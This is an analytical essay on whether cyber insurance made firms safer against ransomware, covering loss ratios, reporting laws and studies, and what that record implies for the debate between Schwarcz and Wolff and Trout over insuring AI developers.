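Some insurance scholars object to judging insurers only by their effect on security, because companies buy insurance to stay in business, and an insurer that gets a customer running again is doing what the customer paid for. When hackers attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company shut its pipeline, petrol ran short in the eastern United States, and the company paid $4.4 million to get going again. Restoring a business is a legitimate aim, and current victims matter as well as future ones. But the same scholars accept that fast, reliable payment encourages more attacks, so their defence of insurers does not rebut Wolff's criticism.

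Kidnap insurance shows that insurers can pay ransoms without driving them up. A small group of specialists negotiates the ransoms, and Woods and Böhme cite research showing that more than 97% of hostages are recovered without ransoms spiralling.

Cyber insurers also send many of their cases to a few negotiators. One of these, Coveware, handled about 150 ransomware cases a month and tracked which gangs kept their promises. It reported that 99% of victims who paid received a key to unlock their files. This information helps victims but may also help the criminals, because people are more willing to pay a gang known to keep its promises.

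The average ransom recorded by Coveware rose from about $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to $155,000 two years later. Insurance was not necessarily responsible, because gangs were also learning to pick richer victims and charge them more. To isolate the effect of insurance, researchers would have to compare similar victims with and without it, which is difficult because firms that buy insurance differ from those that don't. In 2021 Woods and Böhme knew of no study that had settled whether insurers were making ransomware worse.

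### A new privilege and mandatory reporting

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a "Cyber-Incident Response Privilege" to encourage firms to put breach findings in writing again. It would cover the forensic report and the firm's internal discussions after any breach, whether or not a lawyer led the response. The firm could share the report with its insurer or a regulator without losing protection. Security assessments from before the breach would get no new protection, because the interviews gave little sign that fear of lawsuits discouraged firms from doing them.

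On its own, the new privilege would make it harder for customers to sue a careless company, so the proposal also requires breached firms to disclose standard facts about the incident or to preserve technical evidence, such as server logs, for use in court. The privilege would remove lawyers' main reason for withholding reports from insurers, but it would not make insurers ask for them. Some interviewees said that an insurer's decision to ask would depend on whether its rivals did.

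Schwarcz and colleagues suggest improving disclosure by building on the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The law will require covered organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and healthcare to report substantial incidents to the government within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Where applicable, the reports must describe the weaknesses that attackers exploited and the defences in place, which is much of the information that insurers lack.

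These duties depend on a detailed rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which missed its legal deadline for issuing one. The agency sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting review there on 10 November. Once the rule takes effect, reports will go to the Department of Homeland Security, so insurers will benefit only if the government shares what it learns. Schwarcz and colleagues want Congress to extend the reporting duty to all severe incidents, whatever the victim's industry.

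## Whether insured firms have become safer, and what follows for AI insurance

### What insurers changed after the ransomware losses

Ransomware gave insurers a strong reason to care about their customers' security. Kenneally (2022) reports in *Ransomware* that ransomware claims and the cost of payments rose by about 230% from 2018 to 2019. Most large insurers took the full losses a year later. The table shows claims costs as a percentage of premiums for five US cyber insurers, using figures Woods and Wolff took from insurance regulators' reports.

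| Insurer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chubb | 29 | 28 | 61 | 77 | 54 |
| AXA | 57 | 66 | 98 | 87 | 66 |
| AIG | 36 | 55 | 101 | 131 | 48 |
| Travelers | 23 | 32 | 86 | 73 | 35 |
| Hartford | 16 | 32 | 25 | 16 | 16 |

AIG's claims exceeded its premiums two years in a row, while Hartford was barely affected. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many policyholders.

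Insurers also became harder to satisfy. Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place*, spoke to 96 people working in or around the UK market, including underwriters, brokers and police. They concluded that the hard market had raised the security that firms needed before they could buy a policy, and may have pushed firms to improve their backups and adopt multi-factor authentication sooner. For a while, applicants found it harder to switch to a laxer insurer. But some firms could not get useful cover at all, and insurers avoided some industries however good an applicant's security was, so insurance gave firms in those industries no reason to improve.

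Some insurers began to look for evidence that did not come from the applicant. They worked with or bought specialist agencies that had built their own assessment technology, and made deals with cloud companies for direct access to customers' security data. Coalition, the insurer that Woods has worked with, runs decoy computers to attract hackers and learn their methods. According to its figures, which Pain and Romanosky reproduce, 45% of ransomware claims in 2024 began with a break-in through a virtual private network (software that lets staff reach the office network from outside) and another 18% through remote desktop software. An insurer that finds one of these systems insecure can warn the customer without waiting for renewal.

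Woods (2023) argued in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that ransomware had ended the race to the bottom. Woods expected insurers that could measure risk to do well and to nudge their customers towards better security. The forecast could be right about which insurers would prosper even if their customers became no safer.

The lower loss ratios for 2022 do not prove that insured firms became safer, because an insurer that doubles its prices halves its ratio even if nobody's security improves. Multiplying each ratio by the insurer's premiums gives a rough estimate of its claims, which fell from about $364 million in 2021 to $325 million in 2022 at Chubb, and from about $315 million to $142 million at AIG. But AIG collected only 29% more in premiums in 2022 than in 2018, despite very steep price rises, which suggests that it was selling much less cover. That reduction in cover may explain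 the fall in its claims.

### Whether buying insurance changes the risk of an attack

A better test would compare attacks on firms with and without insurance, but a simple comparison is misleading. In a 2022 survey by the security company Sophos, which Mott and colleagues cite, 89% of recent ransomware victims had cyber insurance, compared with 70% of other organisations. This may be partly because firms become keener on insurance after an incident, as Ning found. Criminals may also prefer insured firms, which a member of the REvil ransomware gang called "one of the tastiest morsels" in an interview.

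The insurance broker Marsh, working with the University of St. Gallen, tried to separate these explanations in *MythBusters* (2026). The study uses more than a decade of records on Marsh clients with revenue under $1 billion, some of which bought cyber insurance during that time and some of which never did. The researchers grouped firms whose risk had followed similar trends before any purchase, lined up the buyers by purchase date, and checked whether the risk of buyers and non-buyers diverged afterwards. They also controlled for revenue, number of employees, industry, location and year.

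Suppose that 3% of firms that bought insurance and 3% of firms that didn't suffered an attack in the year before the purchase. If the figure two years later is 5% for both groups, attacks have become more common but insurance has made no difference. If it is 4% for buyers and 5% for the rest, insurance may have prevented one attack per 100 buyers.

Marsh found no evidence that buying insurance increased the risk of a ransomware attack, which should reassure firms that feared it would make them targets. But if buying insurance literally "Doesn't Change Your Risk of an Attack", as in the paper's subtitle, then it doesn't reduce the risk either, which would disappoint anyone who hoped that insurers would make their customers safer.

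The study is too weak to support either conclusion with much confidence. Marsh does not report the number of firms and shows its estimates only as points on a chart with 95% confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell how small an effect the study could have detected. A firm without a cyber policy also has less reason to tell its broker about an attack. If Marsh's records miss such attacks, they make insurance look less protective than it is. Insured firms may also be better defended but more attractive to criminals, and these two effects could cancel out.

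Marsh counted attacks but did not measure the damage they did, which it plans to study next. Its count therefore misses most of the benefit of good backups, one of the main things insurers began to demand, because backups mostly help a firm recover from an attack. Marsh also sells cyber insurance, so it benefits from a reassuring answer. Still, its matching method is far better than the comparison in the Sophos survey, and Ning likewise found no rise in incidents after firms bought cover.

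### Why security purchases are weak evidence

Pain and Romanosky are more positive about insurers' influence, but they rely largely on surveys of what firms bought:

- Delinea, which sells security software, found that 96% of the companies it surveyed had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them.
- Sophos found in 2024 that 76% had spent more on security in order to apply for insurance.
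- The insurer At-Bay found that more than 70% considered cyber insurance important or critical and had increased their security spending over the past year.

All three companies sell either security or insurance. Sophos comes closest to showing that insurance caused the spending, because it asked firms for their reasons. Even so, a manager may credit the insurer with a purchase that the firm would have made anyway.

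Showing that insurance made firms safer requires evidence that a security control works and that insurance led more firms to adopt it. Much of the industry's evidence concerns only whether controls work. Pain and Romanosky's report cites a study in which organisations that regularly tested their attack response plans were less likely to make breach claims. That may be because well-run firms both test their plans and suffer fewer breaches. Even if the tests prevent claims, the study does not show that firms ran them because of their insurance.

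Crediting insurance with all of the improvement among insured firms can greatly overstate its effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that the share of insured firms with multi-factor authentication and good backups rises from 60% to 95%, while among uninsured firms it rises from 60% to 85%. Insurance then explains only 10 of the 35 percentage points. If these controls cut a firm's annual chance of a serious attack from 6% to 2%, insurance has prevented four attacks a year per 1,000 insured firms, whereas crediting it with the whole increase would give 14. Uninsured firms had good reason to improve too. Mott and colleagues note that awareness of ransomware had itself led organisations to make better backups.

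Shauhin Talesh, the legal scholar who reviewed Wolff's history, wrote in a 2021 article with Bryan Cunningham (quoted by Trout) that technology and data were transforming how insurers advertised, underwrote and priced policies, but that the effect on insurers' actual behaviour was minimal and "largely symbolic". The article came early in the hard market, so it is weak evidence about what insurers do now. But customers don't benefit from services they don't use, and in a survey by the insurer QBE, nearly a third of respondents did not know whether their cyber policy came with any free risk-management services.

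Insurers may also have relaxed their security requirements since prices stopped rising. AXA XL's *The Cyber Insurance Conundrum* warns that construction firms handling large payments may get policies despite having minimal controls against fraudulent transfers, and that their standards "have slipped". AXA XL is an insurer criticising its competitors, and it gives no count of such cases. Allianz, by contrast, reports refusing cover to an airport that had weak backups and no multi-factor authentication for remote access. Insurers may have kept the best-known requirements and relaxed others. Comparing application forms from 2021 and 2026 would test this better than asking insurers.

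### The dispute over AI insurance

Some lawmakers want AI companies to pay for the harm their systems cause. The companies would then buy insurance, and insurers would help decide how careful the companies had to be. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that cyber insurance shows why this would do little for safety. They give four reasons: insurers will lack data, they will struggle to assess customers, they won't know which safeguards work, and they will fear catastrophic losses.

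Schwarcz and Wolff make exceptions for self-driving cars and for the narrow guarantees a few insurers sell that an AI product will perform as promised. Self-driving cars crash in public, so insurers can count the crashes and, if there are enough of them, build reliable models. Schwarcz and Wolff are mainly concerned with generative AI and with agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf. For instance, a chatbot might fail to alert anyone about a suicidal user, or an agent might transfer money to the wrong place.

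Cristian Trout, whose work on regulation by insurance appeared in the first section, replies to them in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance, but reports finishing the research before starting the job and receiving no company funding for it. Trout had already consulted for the company and written *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* with its co-founders, Dattani and Kvist. Trout therefore has a substantial professional interest in AI insurance, but the arguments can be checked against the cyber record.

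### Testing in place of past losses

Cyber insurers lacked data because firms hid incidents, and the data they did have went out of date as attackers changed tactics. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to face both problems. Companies don't have to report most AI incidents, and a firm hit by malware may never learn that an AI system wrote it. AI also changes so fast that past losses may not predict future ones well.

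Trout replies that every new risk lacks a loss history, and that AI is easier to test than many earlier technologies. Testers can cheaply attack an AI system to find its weaknesses (red-teaming), whereas nobody can cause a reactor meltdown as a test. Insurers priced nuclear risk quite well even without such tests. Their premiums implied about one serious accident per 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government-commissioned report estimated one per 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

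Red-teaming shows how a system fails when testers attack it. To set a premium, an insurer also needs to know how often failures will happen in ordinary use and what they will cost. The insurer could probably make a decent estimate for a shopping chatbot that quotes wrong prices, but it is much harder to estimate the cost of a failure nobody has thought to test for.

Trout partly agrees. In the longer article, Trout finds that insurers price risks fairly well once they know about them, but can suffer ruinous losses from risks they never considered. Trout counts the cyber losses of 2020 and 2021 among these and blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected systems. Insurers' loss ratios did jump in 2020. But according to Kenneally's figures, ransomware costs had more than tripled in 2019, so the pandemic can't be the whole explanation.

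### What a crude premium can do

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to set premiums mainly by a policyholder's revenue and industry, as cyber insurers did. Few insurers have staff who can inspect an AI system, and competition will discourage them from asking difficult questions. Experts disagree about which safeguards work, beyond general ideas such as audits and testing. A company that made its AI safer would therefore see little change in its premium.

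Trout answers that an insurer can require a safeguard without knowing exactly what it is worth. Cyber insurers now broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. An AI insurer could similarly require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text an AI system will read. Trout also notes that cyber insurers now scan customers continuously. The cyber record only partly supports this argument, because insurers took about two decades to agree on those basics, and Ning found that security scores made no meaningful difference to premiums even in the hard market.

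Trout's more original reply is that crude premiums can still restrain how much a company does, even if they don't reward it for taking care. Suppose an insurer charges 1% of an AI product's revenue. The developer would pay no less if it halved the product's risk, but it would pay twice as much if sales doubled, so it has a reason not to expand too quickly. Trout thinks this matters because competition pushes AI companies to release products faster and more widely than is good for society.

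Whether it works depends on the size of the premium. The retailer in the second section paid $4,964 on revenue of at least $50 million, or about 0.01%, which is very unlikely to have affected how much it sold. Catastrophic AI cover would cost far more. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, or $18 million to $30 million a year for $300 million of cover. But Trout also says the leading developers could afford the high premiums for the cover Trout wants them to carry. If so, the premiums might not slow them down much.

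### A mutual insurer for catastrophes

Many businesses rely on the same few AI models, so a single fault could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to respond by excluding such losses or capping their cover, as they did for cyber risk. Trout agrees that this will happen if governments do nothing, but thinks insurance could help most with catastrophes, because an insurer facing a multibillion-dollar claim can't wait for losses to accumulate before learning how to prevent them.

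Trout proposes a law requiring the few most advanced AI developers to carry about $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not get this cover from a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to sell much more than $500 million of such cover, which would push the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, and so would have a reason to make sure the others were careful. If the developers failed to cooperate, the government could make insurers set up a joint pool instead.

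The model for AI insurance is American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer that covers only members of that organisation. The inspections influence premiums. Abraham and Schwarcz are sceptical of regulation by insurance but accept that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses.

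Nuclear operators also answer to a federal regulator that can revoke their licences, so their safety is not all due to the mutual. Trout acknowledges that the Three Mile Island accident happened while the plants had liability cover from another specialist insurer. Where a company is liable only for negligence, courts judge it largely by what others in its industry do, so Trout warns that an insurer covering the whole industry might save money by keeping standards low. Trout therefore prefers laws that make developers pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless.

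Trout's plan therefore depends on new laws, and it could succeed even if Schwarcz and Wolff are right about how insurers behave without them. Both sides support California's 2025 law requiring large AI companies to report on their risks and safeguards, and both worry that insurers will hire lawyers to hide problems, as some have after cyber breaches. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that liability can help with some AI risks, and that regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards to require. But they want governments to require reporting, audits and tests now, whereas Trout wants governments to create conditions in which insurers would do much of the oversight.

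### AI cover in 2026

Many older business policies cover AI losses by default because insurers wrote them before generative AI became common. Insurers are now preparing to change this, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. More than 60 property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI losses from upcoming policies. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of large insurers' requests for such exclusions.

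A small specialist market is growing at the same time. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, a kind of narrow guarantee that Schwarcz and Wolff exempt from their criticism. Beazley's underwriters ask applicants how they govern their use of AI and make cover conditional on the answers. These questions could encourage better practice, or prove as weak as the early cyber questionnaires, which mostly checked whether applicants had a policy document.

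These specialist policies pay out at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, much less than the largest developers need. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds. CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to check companies' AI safeguards, because cyber insurers never developed a good way to verify what their customers told them.

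Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think fears about insuring AI are exaggerated. They expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance grew in the United States, from almost nothing to $16.6 billion a year. They may well be right, but much of that growth came while insurers asked few questions about security and rarely rewarded it.
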